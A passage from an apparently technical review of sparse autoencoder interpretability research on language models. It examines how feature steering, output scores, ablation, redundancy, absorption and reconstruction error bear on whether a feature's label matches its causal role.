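The strength of the steering may also explain the fall. Galichin and colleagues chose their multiplier after trying values from 1 to 8 on their own model, and none of their 46 features lowered MATH-500 accuracy by more than 4 points. The same multiplier could disturb Gemma much more, because its features have different maximum activations and its residual stream has a different scale.

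To distinguish a role in reasoning from general damage, the researchers could steer with a random direction of the same length and repeat both kinds of steering on questions that need only simple recall. They would also need to count unreadable answers separately. If the random direction lowered GPQA accuracy as much, or if feature 1053 also ruined simple recall, general damage would be the better explanation. If the feature had a much larger effect than the random direction, mostly on questions that need several steps, that would be evidence of a role in reasoning. Ablating the feature would test whether the model normally relies on it.

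### A cue can still be a cause

Ma and colleagues argue that even if steering with a feature improved accuracy, this would not show that the feature represents reasoning. Steering with a feature for "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, and they cite earlier work in which simple wording changes raised benchmark scores. This is a good reason not to label a feature by its steering effect alone.

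A feature that responds only to a word can still help cause a right answer. If writing "wait" makes the model recheck a step and find a mistake, a feature that promotes "wait" contributes to the correction. Galichin and colleagues report that ablation experiments confirmed that their ten words play a functional role in the model's reasoning.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The token injection and paraphrasing results are strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for many individual features, but some of the features Galichin and colleagues found may still improve the model's answers, whatever makes them activate.

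To test whether such an improvement depends on the words, researchers could steer with the feature while preventing the model from writing any of the ten words, and separately insert those words without steering. If blocking the words removed the gain and inserting them reproduced it, the feature would probably be improving answers by making the model write them. If the gain remained when the words were blocked, the feature would have to affect the answer in some other way, perhaps through synonyms or through a change in the reasoning that doesn't depend on wording.

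## Features that read the input and features that change the output

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, and researchers who want to steer a model often pick features by their labels. This works only if a feature that activates on a subject also makes the model write about that subject. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of this assumption on 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics.

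Anthropic added each feature's decoder direction at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests. The model's general knowledge held up between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, so the researchers looked for other effects inside it. Some effects matched the features' labels. For example, raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%.

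Other effects were harder to predict. A feature called "Gender bias awareness" activates on discussions of gender bias. Moving it from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, though a reader could just as easily expect a reduction from the label. It also raised the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age bias. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

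Anthropic had identified these features from the contexts in which they activate, and concluded that there is no inherent reason for those contexts to match the features' effects. The evidence is limited because it covers only 29 features, and the scores come from only ten sampled answers per question. The age result could also mean that the feature's label is too narrow. If the feature responds to prejudice in general, an effect on age bias would be less surprising.

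### An input score and an output score

Arad and colleagues use separate scores for what activates a feature and what it promotes. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly responds to patterns in the text, and an output feature if it mainly changes which tokens the model produces. Both scores use the feature's top 20 logit lens tokens, which are the tokens its decoder direction promotes most directly.

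To compute the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active and take the most strongly activating token from each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also logit lens tokens) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and record its predictions for the next token. They then run it again with the feature's activation raised by ten times the largest feature activation at that point. In each run, they find the logit lens token that the model ranks highest and compute

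P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score S_out is P in the steered run minus P in the original run.

In practice, the rank has little effect on the output score. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th, so with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. On a neutral prompt, the original P is also close to zero. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the logit lens token it ranks highest.

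One feature in layer 8 has spellings of "primary" as its top logit lens tokens. Its input score is 0.822, so it mostly activates on those words, but its output score is only 0.000005. Weak and medium steering had no clear effect on how the model continued "She saw a". Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

The "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue the same sentence with a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model repeated "hair". None of the tokens that activate the feature most are among its logit lens tokens, so its top-activating examples would not have suggested this effect.

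The "primary" feature still has a causal effect, since strong steering completely changed the text. The feature promoted a word that often follows "primary" instead of "primary" itself, and the output score doesn't count that. A feature with a low output score doesn't promote its own logit lens tokens, but it may change the output in another way.

### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

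This fits the idea that a model's earlier layers process the input and its later layers determine the output. But the output score may also favour late features because the logit lens ignores all the layers after a feature, so its token list predicts the feature's effect better when few layers remain. An early feature could have a large effect that the later layers turn into something else, as happened with "primary" and "school".

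Few individual features scored high on both measures. One that did, in layer 18, activates on "contact" and has an output score of 0.215. Steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" is also one of its logit lens tokens, though not near the top of the list. Arad and colleagues found that other features with high input scores also often promote words that go with their top token instead of the token itself. They suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering even when their output scores are high, though they had usable data for only 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

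### How much selection improves steering

To test whether the output score identifies good features for steering, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens and counted how many of the steered feature's logit lens tokens appeared. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random gave no significant improvement. Among late-layer features alone, applying the same threshold raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range of 1.1 to 1.4, so the output score adds information beyond a feature's depth.

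This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens. A hair feature could make the model write about hair, using words like "curls" and "braid", and still score low on both.

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem by using a language model as judge. The judge rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept (C), reads fluently (F) and stays on the topic of the instruction (I). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

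3 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/I)

which is set to 0 if any rating is 0. An answer full of the right concept but with no connection to the instruction therefore scores nothing.

Wu and colleagues had found SAE features relatively ineffective for steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using AxBench's 1,000 concept-feature pairs, and reported that selecting features by output score improved SAE steering two- to threefold. The table gives the main scores. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that learns from examples of each concept, and prompting adds a written prompt that steers the model towards the concept.

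| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

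The two- to threefold gain comes from comparing the new selected features with the published SAE results. Compared with the new run without selection, the selected features score about 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. Most of the improvement at layer 31 appeared without any selection, as the score rose from 0.140 in the published results to 0.387 in the new run. Arad and colleagues suggest that this happened because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Either could also have changed the other methods' scores, so the table doesn't show that selected SAE features are better than ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

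The selected rows also cover fewer concepts. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. Suppose five features score 0.6 and five score 0, for an average of 0.3. Removing the five failures raises the average to 0.6, but no concept has become easier to steer. The output score therefore helps predict which features will work, but it doesn't provide a better feature for a concept whose assigned feature fails.

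### Interpretable features and useful features

If labels were a good guide to effects, SAEs with more interpretable features would also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* using 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered five designs and had roughly 50 to 820 active features per token.

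As in Paulo and colleagues' work, a language model labelled each feature and then predicted new activations from the label. An SAE's interpretability score was the average accuracy of these predictions over 100 features. For steering, the researchers followed the AxBench procedure and had the judge check the steered output for the concept described by the same label. Their steering score therefore measures how well a feature's effect matches a label written from its activations.

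They compared the two scores using Kendall's τ_b, which is based on whether the more interpretable SAE in each pair is also better for steering. If there are no ties, τ_b is the share of pairs where it is better minus the share where it is worse. The result was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this weak correlation may come from sparsity, which could affect both scores. In the group of SAEs with the fewest active features, τ_b was 0.54. In the two groups with the most active features, it was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. The average τ_b across the sparsity groups was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero.

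Selecting individual features by interpretability didn't reliably improve steering either. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features, the average steering score fell by 35% for Gemma 2 2B and 19% for Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% for Qwen.

They propose selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence. Their measure, ΔToken Confidence, uses the same kind of neutral prompt as the output score. In the version they prefer, it is

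ΔC = log(p_original) − log(p_steered)

where each p is the probability of the most likely next token in that run. If steering raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is about −1.39. Features with a large positive or negative ΔC are candidates for steering. The measure doesn't use logit lens tokens, so it can detect a feature that promotes other words. But it also doesn't register which words the feature promotes, so a large value says nothing about whether the effect matches the label.

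| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by ΔToken Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

In these tests, selecting by output score raised the average by 71 to 80%, which is separate evidence that the output score works. The reported 52.52% advantage of ΔToken Confidence over the output score is larger than the table supports. That figure is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the score for all features. Relative to the output score's results, the improvements are 41%, 37% and 13%.

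Even those figures may be too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues measured how well several subsets of features steered the model and kept the best subset. Some subsets had only one or two features, and the best of several small samples usually looks better than it really is. This favours ΔToken Confidence over the output score unless subsets were selected the same way for both.

After this selection, the link between interpretability and steering almost disappeared, with a τ_b of 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict how well the best steering features work. But they compared the steering score of a few selected features with the average interpretability of 100 features from the same SAE. The result shows that a more interpretable SAE isn't a better source of steering features, but leaves open whether the selected features were themselves easy to interpret.

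### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The output score and ΔToken Confidence both depend on a single neutral prompt. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start without any text, by comparing a feature's weights with the weights of other parts of the model. To estimate which tokens would activate a feature, which the logit lens can't do directly, they compute for each token t

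Input match = e · E_t

where e is the feature's row in the encoder and E_t the vector with which the model first represents the token. They compare this with the output match, which is the feature's logit lens score for the token.

The paper calls a feature semantic if its ten best-matching tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoffs are the medians of one chosen layer, so the percentages are better for comparing layers than for estimating how many features are meaningful.

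In the two Gemma 2 models, the share of features with a coherent output match was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was near zero in the first layers and over 50% in the last. The share with a coherent input match was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

The models differ because Gemma 2 uses the same token vectors for reading and for writing, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate ones. The logit lens can therefore return the words that an early Gemma feature reads, which is probably why the input score of Arad and colleagues works there. An early Llama feature that activates only on "primary" might have incoherent logit lens tokens and an input score of zero. To apply the input score to Llama, researchers would probably have to replace the logit lens with the input match.

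Liu and Deng then tested whether a feature's output match predicts its actual effect on the output. They ablated 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, each on the prompt that activates it most, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's best-matching token. For each one, they also ablated a comparison feature that was active at the same position but had no coherent output match. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features.

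Liu and Deng also looked for features that affect where the model's attention goes. Each attention head computes a query and a key from the vector at each position, and a position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. They calculated how much attention each feature would give to every other if the head's only inputs were the features' decoder directions. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries.

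All three models had both kinds at every depth. In Liu and Deng's tests, ablating query specialists changed the attention pattern in the relevant head far more than ablating comparison features did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. For key hubs, the ratios were 9 to 37. The comparison features had decoder directions of similar length but weren't necessarily as active, so part of the difference may be due to larger edits when ablating the specialists and hubs.

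In the Gemma models, this involvement in attention was greatest in the middle layers, where the fewest features matched a coherent set of tokens. In those layers, features without a coherent set also tended to have higher attention scores than features with one, though the two groups' scores overlapped a lot.

### The same feature on different texts

All these scores give a feature one value or one list of tokens, as though its effect were the same on every text. Hoang and colleagues tested that assumption on three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model twice on each of up to 64 texts where a feature is active, first with the SAE's reconstruction and then with the reconstruction minus that feature. Subtracting the first run's logits from the second's gives one vector per text, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

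They then averaged the cosine similarity of these vectors over all pairs of texts. If removing the feature always lowers only the logit for "France", the vectors all point the same way and the average is 1. If it lowers only the logit for "apple" on one text and only the logit for "car" on another, those two vectors are at right angles and their similarity is 0. When a feature's vectors had no single direction, the researchers checked for simpler kinds of variation, such as vectors that all lie within a space of a few dimensions.

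The researchers studied two groups of features. Value-like features relate to a fixed fact, such as the country a city is in. They found these by searching for features that could change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answers about other facts about the city. Pointer-like features relate to an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. These were active on at least 90% of the examples in one of four tasks: copying from a random sequence, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating words.

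| | Features tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 (1%) |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features, or about 0.2%, had a consistent direction. Most of the others had effects spread over many dimensions or fitted none of the patterns. We should expect this of pointer-like features. A feature that helps to copy a word has to promote "apple" when the word is "apple" and "car" when it is "car", so its function can stay the same while the tokens it promotes change.

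The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the researchers selected one by its effects and the other by how often its features are active. The results also come from a single layer near the middle of the model. Removing a feature always changes the activations at its own layer in the same direction, and the variation arises in later layers. Consistent directions should therefore be more common in the last few layers, where Arad and colleagues found most of their output features.

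Effects that vary can still be large. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the pointer-like features for a task together and compared the result with ablating the same number of random features of similar frequency and strength. Ablating the pointer-like features did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. For the word-matching task, removing nine pointer-like features of the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random ones left it at 93.6% on average.

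### Features that fit neither class

The categories of input and output features are useful, but they leave out many features in the middle layers. A feature can score low on both measures for several reasons. It may respond to a subject that many words can express, so the tokens that activate it most will seldom match a list of 20. It may pass information to later features without making any particular token more likely. Or it may change which earlier words the model attends to, like the specialists that Liu and Deng found.

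The scores are therefore more useful as separate measurements than for sorting features into classes. A high input score is evidence about what activates a feature, and a high output score is evidence that the feature can promote certain tokens. Low scores on both only rule out a close match with the feature's logit lens tokens.

The nine features from the word-matching task would probably score low on both. They are active on nearly every prompt in the task, whatever words it contains, and the right answer changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed list of 20 tokens could describe what they read or promote. Yet without them, the model got more than four out of five answers wrong. Attribution could still detect their influence because it measures their effect on the right answer to each prompt.

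## What ablation shows about features found by their activations

Researchers sometimes ablate a feature that seems to represent exactly the relevant concept and find that the output doesn't change. No study gives a general rate for this, because studies differ in how they choose features and in how large a change they count as an effect. The clearest cases come from small models whose structure is known.

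### Small models with known structure

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with fixed rules. One language is arithmetic with the operator written first, so "+ 3 5" is complete and "+ 3" needs one more expression. Another is a fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech, in which only a noun can follow an adjective. The models wrote valid strings more than 99% of the time.

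The researchers trained SAEs on the output of each model's first layer and looked for features that matched the rules. In the arithmetic model, one feature's activation had a correlation of 0.972 with whether exactly one expression was missing. In the English model, another feature had a correlation of 0.985 with adjectives. They then fixed each feature at values from the negative of its maximum activation to its maximum, including zero, and had the model generate text. In the four arithmetic examples printed, the model always added the right number of expressions. Changing the adjective feature had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

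These features tracked the rules almost perfectly, yet neither seemed to affect the output. The English model may still use information about adjectives at that layer, because the SAE allowed up to 128 features to be active on each token, and others may have carried the same information. Menon and colleagues also trained SAEs with an extra loss term that rewards features for having predictable effects on the output. When they changed these SAEs' features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, sometimes several at once, the mix of parts of speech shifted as the grammar predicts, although many more sentences became ungrammatical. So that layer contains part-of-speech information that can change the output, but the first adjective feature had failed to isolate it.

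Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used an even simpler model, trained to compress 32 input properties into 8 numbers and then recover them. It represents 22 of the properties well, each with a known direction. Bal trained SAEs on the 8 numbers and counted a property as found if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest decoder direction was at least 0.90.

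Bal then presented each property alone and ablated the matching feature. In the better of two SAEs, all 22 properties counted as found. The median ablation changed the right output 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average, but ablating two of the 22 features had no effect. In a deliberately worse SAE, 18 properties counted as found, and ablating three features had no effect. These figures come from a re-run under tightly controlled settings. The 77% in the abstract comes from an earlier run and refers to 17 of 22 matches, most of which fell below the 0.90 cutoff.

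All five inert matches have the same explanation. Suppose one property has the direction (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0). A feature with decoder direction (1, 0) has cosine similarity 1 with the first and −1 with the second, so it counts as a perfect match for both. But the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the feature is active only when the first property is present, and ablating it when only the second is present removes nothing.

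These cases show that matching features by direction alone can mislead. Checking the activations would have shown that the feature is never active on the second property, so it would not appear on a list of top-activating features for that property. But it can still steer the model. When Bal added a negative multiple of the decoder direction in one such case, the second property rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average.

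Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. The true directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from prompts with and without the concept and lowered the cutoff to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, but one of the matched features was never active on its concept. The median ablation affected the concept's typical words 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts. The 95% confidence interval, 0.05 to 5.3, includes 1, which would mean that ablation affected both equally. Seven features are too few to establish a rate.

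### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a much larger ablation test on features that each correspond to one word. They chose features whose decoder directions closely match a single token's vector. They then subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar activations.

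The table covers seven pairs of a model and a set of SAEs. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. The third column gives the number of layers in which ablating the chosen features lowered their token's logit significantly more than ablating the random ones did. The last column gives the share of features whose token kept roughly its previous rank when the logit lens was applied at the same layer, immediately after the ablation.

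| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

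The drop was significant in 178 of 208 layers, but many individual features had little effect. Features for content nouns made up about half of a sample of 26,594 features. Only 13% of these noun features changed their token's logit by more than 0.1, enough to change the token's odds by about a tenth. Among features that respond to numbers and digits, 58% did.

The measure may explain some of the small effects. Cho and colleagues read the logit at the positions where the feature is active, which is often just after the word has appeared, so they were often measuring how strongly the model predicts the same word again. A feature that promotes the word that usually comes next, as the "primary" feature did with "school", could have no effect on this measure.

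The effects grew with depth. For GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Early ablations had larger effects on the layers in between. The selection method probably explains part of the increase. Gemma 2 uses the same token vectors for input and output, so a feature that matches a token's vector promotes that token directly, and in late layers little can alter this effect. But selection doesn't explain the whole result, because in eight of nine tests the chosen features had a significantly larger effect than random features that matched a token vector equally well.

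Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, because other features keep the token's rank nearly unchanged. But they tested LlamaScope only on two Llama-based models, which use separate vectors for reading and writing. Removing a direction that matches a reading vector may not change a ranking based on writing vectors, even if no other feature carries the information. Also, in a check of 2,872 LlamaScope features, 70% changed their token's logit in the final output by more than 0.1, which would be surprising if other features could readily replace them.

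Comparisons within one model are better evidence that the choice of SAE matters. In 627 matched pairs of features for the same tokens in Gemma models, BatchTopK features affected later layers more than GemmaScope features did. In a comparison of two SAEs that differed only in their activation function, the TopK features had the smaller effect. A feature's causal role in one SAE therefore may not hold for the corresponding feature in another, even for the same model and token.

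### How often a feature is active and whether it matters

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimated the effect of every feature in seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs ranged from 16,384 to about a million features. They gave each feature an attribution score, the average size of its gradient times its activation over 200 texts, and called it causal if the score exceeded a fixed cutoff. The largest SAE had 15.6 times as many active features as the smallest, but only 4.35 times as many causal ones.

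They also report that about 98% of active features are inert, but this figure follows from the cutoff, which they set so that 2% of the features in the smallest SAE would count as causal. The growth figure also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff ten times lower, the number of causal features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. The scores are also a poor substitute for ablation, since their rank correlation with measured effects was only 0.36 for zero ablation, compared with 0.84 for patching.

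Sarkar and Deka also tested whether features that are active more often are more likely to be causal. They measured only frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, so this is a different question from whether strong activations matter. For example, a feature with an activation of 1 on half of all tokens is active more often, but less strongly, than one with an activation of 100 on 1% of tokens.

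Across 20 SAEs, the rank correlation between how often a feature activated and whether it was causal was 0.24, although the predicted correlation was above 0.70. In three of the four types of SAE, the correlation was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarer features were more likely to be causal. In the fourth type, TopK, it was +0.74.

They explain the exception by saying that TopK links how often a feature is active to how strongly it activates. TopK keeps only the K largest activations on each token, so a feature can be active often only if its activations are often large, and large activations also raise its attribution score. In the other SAEs, a feature can be weakly active on many tokens. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

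The correlations are also hard to interpret. If only 2% of features count as causal, the rank correlation between how often a feature activates and whether it counts as causal can't exceed about 0.24 in either direction, so the values of 0.74 and −0.70 must come from a different cutoff or from comparing whole SAEs. The study gives no good reason to select features by frequency, and it doesn't measure whether the most strongly active features are causal.

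### Features chosen by label for a known task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compared features chosen by their labels with features chosen without them. It used the task on which Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, where the model should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved and the information those heads pass on, including the two names and their order.

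The researchers scored how well a label such as "the right answer is Mary" fits a feature by combining two shares: how many of the texts that activate the feature fit the label, and how many of the texts that fit the label activate the feature. They then tried to change one piece of information in the activations by removing one feature and adding another. In one version, they chose the features with the best-fitting labels. In the other, they ignored labels and searched for the features that brought the activation closest to that of a real sentence with the desired change. An edit succeeded if the model gave the same next word as when they patched in the real activation.

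Edits using features from newer types of SAE worked about as well as edits using features built from the known answers, especially when the researchers ignored the labels in choosing which features to edit. A well-fitting label was therefore not always the best guide. These SAEs had an advantage because they were trained only on sentences of this kind. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary text did worse.

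### Roles that a single ablation can miss

An ablation can change nothing even if the feature has a role. The researcher should first check whether the feature was active, and Bal recommends reporting this alongside every effect of zero. If it was inactive, the researcher needs prompts on which it is active.

**Redundancy.** Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever feature A or feature B is active, and both are active on the prompt.

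| Features set to zero | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Paris" |
| A | "Paris" |
| B | "Paris" |
| A and B | Another word |

Suppose two features, A and B, together determine the answer, but ablating either one alone has no effect. Attribution can miss them too, because both gradients are zero if the two features together are more than enough to bring the logit to its maximum. Integrated gradients would attribute part of the effect to each feature.

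A researcher can test whether A is redundant or inert by ablating it when B, the possible substitute, is already missing. If A is inert, ablating it will still have no effect. But she usually doesn't know which feature is the substitute, and 300 active features form 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. A practical alternative is to ablate features with similar labels or decoder directions together and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. Hoang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their pointer-like features.

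**Later layers may compensate for an ablation.** The circuit that Makelov and colleagues study includes "backup name mover heads", attention heads that can copy the right name when the main ones are missing. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the logit for "Mary". If a backup head adds an extra 2.5 after the feature is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.5.

The test is to repeat the ablation while holding the backup head's output at its original value. The logit would then fall by the full 3, while an inert feature would still have no effect. Holding every later layer fixed would block too much, because it would also remove any effect the feature has through those layers. Cho and colleagues' rank figures can't show this kind of compensation, because they are measured at the ablated layer, before any later layer has run.

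**Splitting.** A larger SAE often divides one feature into several narrower ones, such as separate features for "the" in physics and in mathematics texts. Suppose ablating one feature for capital cities lowers the correct answer's logit by 2 on every prompt. If a larger SAE splits that feature into ten, each active on a tenth of the prompts, ablating one of them lowers the logit by only 0.2 on average.

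In Sarkar and Deka's results, the number of causal features fell from 328 to 171 as the SAE grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, and later rose again. They suspect that splitting explains the dip, but they couldn't test this properly because they hadn't saved the decoder directions. One way to test for splitting is to measure the effect only on prompts where the narrow feature is active, which would give 2 again in the example, and then ablate the related features together. An inert feature would have no effect on its own prompts and add nothing to the group's effect.

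In absorption, a general feature can be inactive on texts that clearly contain its concept because a more specific feature activates instead. Bal cites a 2024 study in which Chanin and colleagues found this in language models and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose a model represents a text about a dog as one unit of an "animal" direction plus one unit of a perpendicular "dog" direction. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so using two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single dog feature whose decoder direction contains both has a length of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by leaving the animal feature inactive on dogs. Ablating the animal feature then has no effect on texts about dogs, even if the model uses the information that a dog is an animal.

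To test for absorption, a researcher can remove the animal direction from the activations, regardless of which features are active. If the model's answers about animals change, the model was using information that the animal feature failed to capture. The researcher can also ablate the dog feature and check whether the model gets worse at recalling general facts about animals as well as facts about dogs.

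**Information in the reconstruction error.** Ablation removes only the amount of a feature that the SAE detected. In the first section's example, feature 4 had an activation of 4, but the vector x extended 5 units in its direction, so subtracting the feature's contribution leaves 1 unit behind. In the toy model, Bal kept the same active features but adjusted their activations to minimise the reconstruction error. For an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the activations rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. For a TopK SAE, the average activation hardly changed.

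Other information may be missing from the features altogether. To test for this, Makelov and colleagues replaced an activation a with

average of a + (a − â)

where â is the SAE's reconstruction. This keeps the error but removes what the features say about the particular sentence. If the model still prefers "Mary" to "John", the error contains information about the answer. Standard SAEs trained on sentences of this kind did well on the test, while those trained on ordinary text did not.

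To check whether the SAE's error is masking a feature's effect, a researcher can ablate the feature in a run that uses only the SAE's reconstruction and leaves out the error, as Hoang and colleagues did. If the effect appears only in that run, the error was masking it. Menon and colleagues already ran their models on the reconstruction alone, so masking by the error can't explain their null results.

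An ablation experiment can miss a feature's effect if it uses the wrong output measure or prompts. Counting right answers misses small effects, which is why Makelov and colleagues use the logit difference. It averages about 3.3 in their sentences, so an ablation that typically lowers it to 2.8 may leave accuracy unchanged. An average can also hide an effect if the ablation raises the logit on some prompts and lowers it on others.

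The choice of prompts matters just as much. Sarkar and Deka studied 56 features that earlier work had linked to subject-verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70m. On sentences that test agreement, 55 of them were among the top 5% of features by attribution. On general text, the same method recovered only 4% of them. Someone who ablated these features on general text could easily conclude that they do nothing.

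The follow-up test uses prompts that require the behaviour and compares the full next-token probability distribution before and after the ablation. If the distribution stays the same on every prompt, no other measure of the next token could show an effect on those prompts.

For GemmaScope features in Gemma-3-1B, only 9 of 26 layers showed a significant drop, which Cho and colleagues attribute to smaller effects rather than to no effect. A significance test alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it can miss a small effect when there is too little data. A confidence interval can help by showing how large the effect could plausibly be. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 logits rules out all but tiny average effects on the prompts tested, whereas one from −1 to 1 is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

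## How steering and patching can mislead

An ablation can fail to reveal a feature's role. Researchers can also infer a role that the feature doesn't have, because an edit can change the output even if the feature normally plays no part in producing that output.

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" because it recalls a fact about the landmark. The model also has a pizza feature, which makes "Rome" more likely when active but is inactive on this prompt. If a researcher adds enough of the pizza feature to "The Louvre is in", the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The feature can therefore change which city the model names, but the model doesn't use it to find a landmark's city. It was inactive on the Colosseum prompt, so ablating it there would not change the answer.

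Other cases are harder to detect, because the edited direction does differ between the prompts being compared.

### Activations outside the natural range

Strong steering can produce activations that no text produces. Suppose a later unit outputs only the part of its input above 10, and on ordinary text a feature never feeds it more than 6. The feature then has no effect on the unit. Steering the feature at a strength of 25 makes the unit output 15, which may change the answer through a connection in the weights that the model never otherwise uses.

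Grant and others (2025) call such activations divergent. They consider the divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. Sutter, Yao and colleagues discuss the study in *Parasite Features* (2026).

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, showed how much can depend on the strength of steering. They repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using a public SAE with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Some features worked as expected. Steering with a coffee feature at a strength of 2 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Others were less predictable:

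| Feature's label | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
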